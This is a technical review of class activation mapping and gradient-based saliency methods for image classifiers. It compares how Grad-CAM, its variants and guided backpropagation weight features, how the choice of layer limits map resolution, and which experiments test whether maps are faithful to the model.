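$$w^c_k=\sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}),\qquad \alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

Lerma and Lucas (2022) derive the right-hand formula in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients* by simplifying the one in common use. The coefficient $\alpha$ is close to 1/2 whenever the second term of the denominator is small, and they found that this term is usually small. For a sample image in VGG-16, most of the coefficients were between about 0.48 and 0.53, and the pattern held over 10,000 images. Rescaling the map removes the common factor of 1/2, so Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as ordinary Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging.

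In the worked example, this simpler method gives channel weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The map is no longer blank, with values of 3 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right. The exact formula gives rather different values of about 0.86 and 0.5, because the invented gradients are much larger than those in Lerma and Lucas's sample. It is also undefined at one position in the second feature map, where a gradient of −1 makes the denominator 2 − 1 × 2 = 0. The ReLU discards that gradient anyway, but a program that computes the fraction first has to guard against dividing by zero. Lerma and Lucas found the same instability in real networks, with a few coefficients as extreme as −1.4 million.

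They also object that the derivation uses a single equation per class to determine a separate coefficient for every cell, although that equation has infinitely many solutions. The derivation then treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating, even though they depend on the activations. The method can still be useful if its derivation is wrong, but the derivation gives no reason to trust its maps.

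Two experiments suggest that Grad-CAM++ owes most of its advantage to dropping the negative gradients. In both, researchers multiplied the image by its heat map, which darkens the unmarked regions, and reran the network on the result. When Lerma and Lucas did this for 4,219 images, the probability that the network gave to the class was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with positive gradients alone. When they computed the maps from probabilities instead of logits, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.25.

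Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the reverse by putting the negative gradients back. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the class probability fell by an average of 28.54% with Grad-CAM and 19.53% with Grad-CAM++. When Grad-CAM++ kept the negative gradients, the fall was 32.43%, worse than with Grad-CAM. Without the rule that discards negative values, the more elaborate coefficients in Grad-CAM++ did not improve on Grad-CAM's plain average.

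Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare that rule to the ones in deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The similarity is a little worrying, because the pictures from those two methods barely depend on the class.

### XGrad-CAM and Score-CAM

XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per feature map but weights each cell's gradient by its activation when averaging, so gradients in inactive cells have no effect. In the example, the channel weights are 3 and 1 and the map is 12 and 2, the same as HiResCAM's, because each feature map has only one active cell. In a network with one fully connected layer, XGrad-CAM's map sums to the logit minus the bias, so it also can't be blank for a class with a logit above its bias. But if a feature is active in several places, XGrad-CAM spreads its total effect over them in proportion to activation, regardless of where the effect came from.

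*Score-CAM* (2019) doesn't use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it so that only the regions where the feature was active stay visible. The network's score for this masked image determines the channel's weight. The version in *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) subtracts the score for a black image. A feature map then gets a negative weight if its masked image scores lower than black, so the final map can still be blank. The version described in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* puts the scores through a softmax, which makes every weight positive. The map then can't be blank as long as some feature is active, even for a class that isn't in the picture.

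Score-CAM needs a separate run of the network for every feature map. With ResNet-50, processing the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set would take more than 32 hours, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, lists heavy computation and sensitivity to the design of the mask as recurring problems of gradient-free variants. Gradient-based variants have recurring problems with saturation, low resolution and uncertain faithfulness.

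A variant that avoids blank maps doesn't necessarily have better channel weights. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) estimated how much each feature map in VGG-16 contributed to the class score, known as its Shapley value, by adding the maps in random orders and averaging the change in the score that each one produced. They then measured how similar each method's weights were to these contributions, where 1 means exactly proportional. On 500 ImageNet images, Grad-CAM scored 0.489, XGrad-CAM 0.406, Grad-CAM++ 0.385 and Score-CAM 0.195. Ablation-CAM, which removes one feature map at a time and records the fall in the class score, reached 0.972.

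These figures are somewhat unfair to Grad-CAM, because its channel weight is an effect per unit of activation, whereas a Shapley value is the effect of the whole feature map. In the earlier example with a pooled head, Grad-CAM's map was exact, yet the agreement between its weights (0.25 and −0.25) and the contributions (1 and −0.5) was only 0.95. Still, the ranking doesn't support the idea that Grad-CAM++ or Score-CAM weighs the features more accurately than Grad-CAM does.

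### Pooled heads, and what the fuller maps leave out

Defenders of the first view can reply that averaging the gradients cannot cause a blank map at the last convolutional layer of a network with a pooled head, because Grad-CAM, CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map there. If a ResNet gives a blank map at that layer, switching to HiResCAM won't help. Averaging can still distort the map if the user picks an earlier layer, where the gradient can differ from cell to cell.

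Results for Grad-CAM++ roughly fit this division. On ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that it reduced the average fall in class probability from Grad-CAM's 82.86% to 62.75% for AlexNet and from 46.56% to 36.84% for VGG-16, both of which have flattened heads. For ResNet-50, which has a pooled head, the fall decreased only from 30.36% to 28.90%. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* reports a small difference in the opposite direction for ResNet-50, 13.84% for Grad-CAM and 14.27% for Grad-CAM++. This pattern is what one would expect if negative gradients do most of their harm through averaging in flattened heads, but it is only suggestive because the networks differ in many other ways.

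Averaging may also have an advantage. The same paper argues that a deep network's gradients can be noisy, while its feature maps preserve the layout of the image more dependably. On this account, averaging keeps the Grad-CAM map closer to the feature maps, though the map no longer divides the score exactly. This may be reasonable when the aim is a smooth outline of an object, but it works poorly if the average has the wrong sign, as in the worked example.

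The more serious objection applies to variants that discard negative gradients, because they avoid blank maps partly by hiding evidence against the class. Suppose that in the example with the flattened head, the first feature also has a value of 1 in the top-right cell, where its weight is −2. That cell lowers the logit by 2, from 14 to 12. The methods now give these heat maps:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom right |
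|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit | 12 | −2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| pGrad-CAM without smoothing | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Using only positive gradients makes the top-right cell brighter than the bottom-right one, although the top-right cell lowered the score and the bottom-right cell raised it. XGrad-CAM shows the two as equal. HiResCAM and pGrad-CAM get both cells right, but they can differ from each other when several features are active in one place. In the earlier cell where one feature adds 3 and another subtracts 4, HiResCAM leaves the cell dark. pGrad-CAM drops the −4 and shows 3, so a location that counted against the class appears to support it.

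This can also happen with a pooled head, and it matters most for classes that the image doesn't support. With hundreds of feature maps, nearly every active location will contain a feature with a positive weight for any given class, so without the negative weights the map will almost certainly be bright somewhere. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, a ResNet-18 rated the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, as the least likely of 1,000 classes for a photograph of a cat and a dog. The paper criticises the orchid maps from three variants that apply a ReLU before the final sum, including Grad-CAM++, for focusing on the animals.

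## Third view: coarseness comes from the layer, not the weighting

HiResCAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM weight the feature maps differently, but they all return one value for each cell of the layer they read, so a layer with 49 cells gives a map with 49 cells. The third view is that a finer map requires a layer with more cells, not better weights. This view explains less about blank maps, because a grid of any size can be zero everywhere.

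### How far apart the cells are

VGG-16 halves the width and height of its grid four times before the last convolutional layer, so an image 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 224/16 = 14 cells wide, with neighbouring cells 16 pixels apart. ResNet-50 halves the grid five times, which leaves 224/32 = 7 cells, 32 pixels apart. Within one network, reading the map just one layer later can also make it coarser. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, read VGG-16 after its fifth and last pooling layer, just past the layer that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and got 7 by 7 cells instead of 14 by 14.

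Bilinear interpolation then gives each pixel between the cells an average of the four nearest cell values, with nearer cells counting for more. If one cell in a 14 by 14 map is 1 and its neighbour is 0, the pixels between them step down evenly through 15/16, 14/16 and so on. Grad-CAM computed nothing between the two cells, so the slope comes only from interpolation, even though it looks like evidence gradually fading. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so interpolation never creates a new peak between cells.

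A single bright cell becomes a blob 32 pixels wide at its base on a 14 by 14 grid, and 64 pixels wide on a 7 by 7 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around objects by keeping everything above 15% of the map's maximum. That threshold turns a lone bright cell into a box about 27 pixels wide on the first grid and 54 on the second, whether the evidence was a whole face or one whisker.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, warn that such heavy enlargement adds artefacts and hides fine detail. Their example is a dermatologist who needs to check whether a mole's border is irregular, and a map that only shows where the mole is doesn't help with that.

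### What a cell can respond to

The spacing of the cells is not the same as their receptive field, which is the area of the input image that can affect a cell. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) explains how to work it out layer by layer. Write $r$ for the width of the receptive field and $j$ for the spacing of the cells, both in pixels. A layer whose filters are $k$ cells wide and move $s$ cells at a time changes them to

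$$r' = r + (k-1)\,j,\qquad j' = s\,j.$$

Both start at 1. The convolutions in VGG-16 have $k=3$ and $s=1$, so each adds $2j$ to the receptive field. The pooling layers have $k=2$ and $s=2$, so each adds $j$ and doubles the spacing. VGG-16 arranges its 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, with a pooling layer after each block:

| Last convolution of block | Grid | Cell spacing (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
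|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 × 5 |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 × 14 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 × 40 |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 × 92 |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 × 196 |

A cell in the last layer can therefore respond to an area 196 pixels wide. That area covers about three quarters of the image and is about 150 times as large as the 16 by 16 block that the heat map colours for the cell. For ResNet-50, the same rule gives a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the image.

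These figures exaggerate the problem, because the pixels in a receptive field don't matter equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. Pixels near the centre have more influence because they reach the cell by more routes. For instance, with two layers of filters three cells wide, a cell's value depends on a row of five pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to it.

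As more layers are added, this pattern approaches a Gaussian bell curve. Luo and colleagues derived this for simple networks with equal or random weights. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. (In the paper on computing receptive fields, that term means the full theoretical area.) In a stack of $n$ similar layers, the full receptive field grows in proportion to $n$ but the effective one only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the effective field takes up a shrinking share of the full one.

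The effective field can still be much wider than a cell. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label the parts of street scenes, with output cells 16 pixels apart, as in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 pixels, or about nine cells, after it. Adding up the spread from each layer gives a rough estimate for VGG-16. If all the filter weights were equal and the pooling layers took averages, about 95% of a cell's sensitivity along each axis would fall within 106 pixels, or between six and seven cells.

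A bright cell therefore does not show that its evidence lies within its own block of pixels. The cell over a dog's ear might be bright because of the muzzle. This also limits the proofs behind the first two views, which concern cells of a feature map, not pixels. Setting one cell to zero removes exactly that cell's term from the logit, but covering the matching block of pixels changes many cells at once and may leave the bright one partly intact.

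### Reading a shallower layer

Reading an earlier layer makes the map finer, but each cell then covers less of the image. In block 3 of VGG-16, cells are only 4 pixels apart and have receptive fields of 40 pixels. A window that size often shows an edge or a patch of fur rather than a whole dog, and how that edge or patch affects each class score still depends on the later layers.

Selvaraju and colleagues saw the maps get worse at earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and ResNets gave a similar result. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with larger changes where the network shrinks the grid. Maps from the last set of blocks marked the cat and the dog correctly, but maps from earlier sets, which have finer grids, did not highlight them. The 18- and 50-layer ResNets showed the same trend. Selvaraju and colleagues judged all of this by eye from a handful of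 pictures.

*MalariAI* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison, using Grad-CAM++ on a classifier of malaria parasites in small crops from blood smears. It compares the share of the map's brightness that falls inside the box around a cell with the share expected by chance for a box of that size. After an initial result no better than chance, the researchers tried four layers of the same trained classifier. Only one beat chance by more than a trivial margin. Its grid was just 4 by 4, and the layer one block earlier did worse with a grid of the same size. Grid size can't explain that difference, so depth must have mattered too.

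Grad-CAM's channel weights also work poorly in shallow layers. Suppose a four-cell feature map for vertical edges has a value of 2 at a cat's whisker, 2 at a fence post and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient of the "cat" logit is 3 at the whisker, −1 at the post and 0 in the other two cells. The channel weight is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the whisker and the post the same value, 1. Feature maps in deeper layers tend to respond more to things like whole faces, which are more likely to have the same meaning wherever they appear.

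### LayerCAM and a weight for every position

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, set out to make maps that are usable at any layer, so that they could combine rough locations from deep layers with fine detail from shallow ones. LayerCAM gives each position its own weight, which is the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$M^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

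In the example, the whisker gets 3 × 2 = 6 and the fence post gets 0. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the outer ReLU changes nothing, and the formula is the same as Han and Kim's pGrad-CAM without the smoothing. It shares the flaw of hiding evidence against the class.

Qiu and colleagues measured how well several methods cope with shallower layers of VGG-16. For 2,000 ImageNet images, they kept the half of the pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with a blurred version, and recorded how far the class probability fell. A smaller fall is better. The average falls, in per cent, were:

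| Layer read | Grid | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling layer | 14 × 14 | 44.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 |
| Third pooling layer | 28 × 28 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 27.3 |
| Second pooling layer | 56 × 56 | 83.8 | 57.1 | 30.8 |

In a removal test, Grad-CAM's results worsen by 39 percentage points from the coarsest grid to the finest, while LayerCAM's worsen by less than 7. Score-CAM uses no gradients but still loses 24 points, so noisy gradients can't be the whole reason for the decline. The factor Score-CAM shares with Grad-CAM is a single weight for each feature map. Removal tests have problems of their own, but these differences are large.

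They also complicate the third view. On the same 14 by 14 grid, LayerCAM does 20 points better than Grad-CAM, so the weighting greatly affects a map's quality even though it can't change the number of cells. A finer layer is also of little use when each feature map gets only one weight. It seems fairer to say that the layer limits how much detail a map can show, and the weighting determines how much of that detail is useful.

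Researchers disagree about whether shallow layers hold enough information about the class. *CAMERAS* (2021) treats their insensitivity to class as a limit on resolution, and cites evidence that fusing several layers can make maps worse. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) reports class-specific maps even from shallow layers. Because gradients become erratic far from the output of a deep network, it replaces them with scores passed back from the output by fixed rules. If that is right, some failures at shallow layers come more from poor weights than from missing information. Eshghi and colleagues caution that higher resolution can amplify noise when a method targets the class only weakly.

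CAMERAS itself uses one layer and runs the network on the image at several sizes. At 448 pixels, for example, ResNet-50's last layer has 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The network does compute the extra cells, but for an enlarged image in which every object is twice as wide.

### Carrying the deep map down

Several methods start with the map from a deep layer and use shallower layers only to sharpen it. *Poly-CAM* (2022) enlarges the coarse map and adjusts it according to local variations in the previous layer's activations, then repeats this for earlier layers. A normalisation step ensures that regions that were bright in the coarse map stay bright. Domeniconi and colleagues' RefineCAM multiplies maps from shallow layers by maps from deep ones.

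Qiu and colleagues' own method, FG-CAM, divides each cell's value at the last layer among the cells that feed into it, using the same rule as c-MWP. In the test above, FG-CAM built on Grad-CAM had an average fall of 18.7% on the coarsest grid, 19.6% on the middle one and 19.7% on the finest, so the finer maps did almost as well as the coarsest.

That is a good result, but weaker evidence about the added detail than it might appear. A method that takes its bright regions from the deep map should keep most of its score at any resolution, because the same broad areas stay visible. Poly-CAM's detail comes from activations, which show where a feature was present but not whether the class score depended on it there.

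### A radio-signal detector

In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, Imran (2026) took the heat map from an intermediate layer because the final convolutional layer was too coarse. The detector searches radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial technology. Each recording is an image of frequency against time with 256 frequency channels, and a typical signal is a line one or two channels wide. The final layer has an 8 by 8 grid, so each cell spans 32 channels and the map can't show where in that band the line lies. The intermediate layer has a 16 by 16 grid, so each cell spans 16 channels.

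Imran inserted artificial signals into real recordings, made maps with and without each signal, and subtracted one from the other to cancel the background. Imran then divided the average difference along the signal's path by the average along the paths of other signals. A ratio above 1.3, a threshold fixed in advance, counted as attention that followed the signal. Each test used 12 samples. For pulsed signals, which the detector almost always missed, the ratio was 2.81. The layer had apparently responded to these signals, although the final score hardly changed.

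For steeply drifting lines the ratio was only 1.06, and cell size again limited the comparison. All 12 lines started within a range of 26 channels, or about 1.6 cells, so the comparison paths ran through much the same cells as the signal. On the 8 by 8 layer, that range would have been narrower than a single cell. Imran concludes that attention on a line only means attention in the band that contains it. Even this may overstate the precision, because a cell's receptive field can extend into neighbouring bands.

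Two further checks support the maps. When Imran scrambled the detector's weights, the new maps had almost no rank correlation with the old ones (0.029). Imran also expected that erasing the three regions the map ranked highest would remove at least half of the signal's effect on the score in 9 of 12 samples, but this happened in only 3, 4 and 7 samples for three groups of detected signals. In a later, unplanned analysis, erasing six regions removed between 68% and 85% of the effect, compared with at most 12% for random regions. The maps therefore pointed to regions that mattered, but the evidence was more spread out than Imran had expected.

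Imran ran these tests only on the 16 by 16 layer, so it is unclear how much information about the signal was lost by moving to a shallower layer. The loss may be smaller than for an ImageNet classifier, because the detector only has to distinguish signal from no signal, not tell similar classes apart.

### The patch grid of vision transformers

Vision transformers, an alternative to convolutional networks, cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to a normalisation layer in the last block, arranges the tokens as a grid, and enlarges the result by bilinear interpolation. A common model, ViT-B/16, has patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Kibria and Lafond (2026) used other saliency methods on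 this model in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*. Their maps had the same grid, so they tested them by masking whole patches instead of single pixels.

In a model like this, the grid is the same size in every block, so a shallower layer doesn't have finer cells. A finer map needs smaller patches or a larger image. The position of a bright cell may also be an even weaker guide to where the evidence was, because a token can take in information from any other patch, starting in the first block. Eshghi and colleagues note that convolution has locality built in, whereas transformers use attention to relate distant parts of the image.

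### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM seems to avoid this coarseness. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that a Grad-CAM map located the cat in a picture but did not show why the network called it a "tiger cat". Multiplying the map by the guided backpropagation picture brought out the cat's stripes, from which they concluded that the stripes were important for the prediction. They also tried deconvolution in place of guided backpropagation and got similar results, but with artefacts and generally more noise.

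The stripes come from the second factor, guided backpropagation. Suppose two neighbouring cells of the Grad-CAM map have values of 1 and 0.8 and lie 16 pixels apart. The enlarged map changes by only 0.05 between two pixels that are 4 pixels apart on the line joining the cells. If one of those pixels is on a dark stripe and the other is on plain fur, and guided backpropagation gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the product will be roughly nine times as bright on the stripe, with almost none of that contrast coming from Grad-CAM.

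Guided backpropagation is sharp mostly because it traces edges in the image, and it gave nearly identical pictures for the cat and the dog, so the stripes would appear in its picture for "dog" too. Multiplying that picture by the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" removes the dog and keeps whatever edges lie on the cat, whether or not the network used them to identify the breed. The product therefore can't show that the network relied on the stripes, though it may well have.

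Selvaraju and colleagues' results fit this division of labour. Adding the coarse map to guided backpropagation made the crowd workers clearly more accurate, so the coarse factor supplied information about the class. Adding guided backpropagation to the coarse map barely raised the correlation with occlusion maps. That comparison may slightly understate the value of the fine detail, since an occlusion map made with large patches can't show it. For their illustrations, Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35, far wider than a stripe.

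Guided Grad-CAM doesn't help with blank maps either. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so if the Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere, the product is too.

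## Fourth view: the look of a map is no evidence of faithfulness

Two of the blank maps in the earlier worked examples look identical, but the one for "bus" is right and the one from the flattened head is wrong. The fourth view is that appearance can't settle the question for sharp maps either, and that only experiments on the model can show whether a map is faithful. Its main example is deconvolution.

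When Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution, they checked its pictures against the model. They slid a grey square across an image and recorded how strongly a feature map in the top convolutional layer responded. The response dropped when the square covered the structure shown in the deconvolution picture, which is decent evidence that deconvolution shows what excites a feature map. It isn't evidence that deconvolution explains a class score. They also recorded the class probability, and in two of their three examples it didn't follow the picture. In one, the strongest feature map responded to text on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other, the feature map picked out faces, while the classifier depended on a dog.

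### Three backward rules

Plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ in what happens to the backward signal at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, set out the three rules side by side. Write $y$ for the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ for the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. The plain gradient lets $R$ through if $y$ is positive, deconvolution lets it through if $R$ itself is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both. Four units cover all the combinations:

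| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value $y$ | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Backward signal $R$ | 5 | −2 | 4 | −3 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient gives the effect of a small change correctly. Raising unit 2 would lower the class score, but deconvolution and guided backpropagation both drop the −2. Unit 3 was off, so a small change there would have no effect, yet deconvolution passes on a signal of 4. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it a clear drawback of both modified rules that they cannot identify negative influence.

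Deconvolution also depends on max pooling. If a block of a feature map holds 0, 3, 1 and 0, the network passes on only the 3, and deconvolution records its position. On the way back, the whole signal for that block goes to the recorded position. The backward pass therefore uses a record of where the image activated each filter, and that record is the same for every class. Springenberg and colleagues had replaced max pooling with ordinary convolutions, so their network had no such record. Deconvolution works poorly without one, and according to Wang and colleagues, this is why Springenberg's group developed guided backpropagation.

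### How the photograph comes back

Nie and colleagues analyze these rules in an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. They draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. They prove that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user picks.

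The reason is easiest to see for a single patch. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the layer has four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A filter's ReLU is on only if multiplying the filter and the patch pixel by pixel gives a positive sum, which is true of the first two filters. The average of all four is (0, 0), but the average of the two that are on is (1, 0), the patch itself. For a large number of random filters $w$ and a patch $y$ of length $\lVert y\rVert$, the corresponding average is

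$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. So the filters that respond to a patch add up to a rescaled copy of it.

On the backward pass, each filter is also multiplied by its weight for the chosen class. Those weights average zero, so with the plain gradient the positive and negative copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the copies add up. Without max pooling, deconvolution discards the negative weights too, but it includes the filters that were off:

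| | Average class weight | Average filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Zero | Copy of the patch | Noise |
| Deconvolution, no pooling | Positive | Zero | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Copy of the patch | Copy of the patch |

With max pooling, deconvolution nearly fits the third row instead of the second. The largest value in a block is usually positive, so the recorded positions mostly send the signal to filters that were on. They don't match those filters exactly, because a block can contain several positive values or none. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the texture-like artefacts in deconvolution maps.

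Small filters also matter, because a layer needs on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters to bring the error below $\epsilon$, where $p$ is the number of weights in each filter. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, $p$ is 27, and an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so a layer of such units would need about 15 million of them for the same error.

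The experiments agreed with the theory. Nie and colleagues first tested a photograph of a tabby cat on a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while deconvolution and the plain gradient produced noise. After they added a max-pooling layer, deconvolution produced a recognisable cat too. In a fully connected random network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. In a VGG-16 with random weights, deconvolution and guided backpropagation both recovered the fine detail of the photograph, even though the network could not classify images.

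### Trained networks

The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, because their weights aren't independent random draws. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters keep only part of the photograph. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so they remove patches without edges, and later convolutional layers remove more. Nie and colleagues call what remains a partial recovery of the image.

Their argument that this screening is the same for every class is less rigorous. They picked two units at random in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found that the units' weights had very similar histograms, and inferred that all such units send back nearly the same picture. That doesn't follow, because two units can have the same set of weights attached to quite different inputs.

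The experimental evidence is stronger. For 10,000 ImageNet images, the researchers made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. In both a random and a trained VGG-16, the distance was much larger for plain gradients than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. The researchers also loaded trained weights into the layers of VGG-16 before its last convolutional block and left the rest random. The guided backpropagation map was almost the same as in the fully trained network, although the random layers included all those that turn features into class scores.

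In another experiment, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. This is good evidence against those two methods but weaker evidence for plain gradients, because gradient maps are noisy and might change just as much after a tiny change that didn't affect the classification.

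Nie and colleagues conclude that the pictures are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. That is a little too strong for trained networks, because their early filters determine which parts of the photograph remain in the picture. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets maps made with modified backward rules more favourably, as representing the information the network used rather than a score for each input. On that reading, a bright edge may show that the network processed the edge, but not that the edge counted in favour of the class.

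### Other rules that lose the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested a wider range of methods that replace the gradient with a custom rule, including deconvolution. For 200 images, it compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. It measured their similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. One group of methods scored very close to 1, and the rest between 0.4 and 0.8.

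For part of the first group, there is a proof. Excitation backprop, the method underlying c-MWP, passes on only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose a layer has two units and the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the starting signals are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", one such layer turns them into (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and a second turns them into (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). Each layer multiplies the gap between them by 0.3, so five layers reduce it from 1 to about 0.002. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same vector. The class can then affect only the brightness of the map, and rescaling the map removes that effect.

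The subtraction in c-MWP makes its maps more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that the signals still converge in the layers below. The theorem doesn't apply to deconvolution and guided backpropagation, because the ReLU on the backward signal makes the process non-linear. Their pictures lose information about the class for the reason Nie and colleagues gave. Grad-CAM avoids both problems because it propagates true gradients back only to the chosen layer.

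### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues developed a general test for this kind of failure in 2018. If a map explains a model, it should change when the model changes. They scrambled the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the first, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also scrambled layers one at a time, and repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

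In a second test, the researchers randomised the training labels instead and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. A map that still neatly outlined a digit would be misleading, because this network had not learned what any digit looks like.

They measured similarity in four ways: SSIM, the correlation between summaries of edge directions in each part of the map, rank correlation of signed values, and rank correlation of absolute values. As a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

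Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so it isn't surprising that both failed. For one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

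Adebayo and colleagues compared this behaviour to an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that finds sharp transitions without a model or training. Its output can coincide with the parts of an object that a person would expect to matter. They also showed how edges can appear in the gradient of a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, their states differ, so the gradient changes.

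Deconvolution was not among their methods, but Sixt and colleagues tested it by scrambling VGG-16 from the last layer to the first. It failed because its maps did not depend on the later layers. The team also found a bug in the original guided backpropagation code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were scrambled. The X-ray comparison may therefore exaggerate the problem. The failure for the later layers still holds, because Sixt and colleagues reproduced it by scrambling only VGG-16's output layer, which left the guided backpropagation map the same.

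### Does the result depend on the task?

An MNIST image shows one digit on an empty background. A network with random weights will respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a faithful map of a trained network should also mark the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that similar maps from the two networks are then no evidence against the method. They call this confounding because the task determines both the trained weights and the images used for the comparison, so it can hide the effect of the weights on the map. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since many of its photographs show a single centred object.

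Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a random network's map should differ from the correct map. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. They also placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify the pair by the espresso. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed these tests, marking the object that determined the label and giving visibly different maps for the random network.

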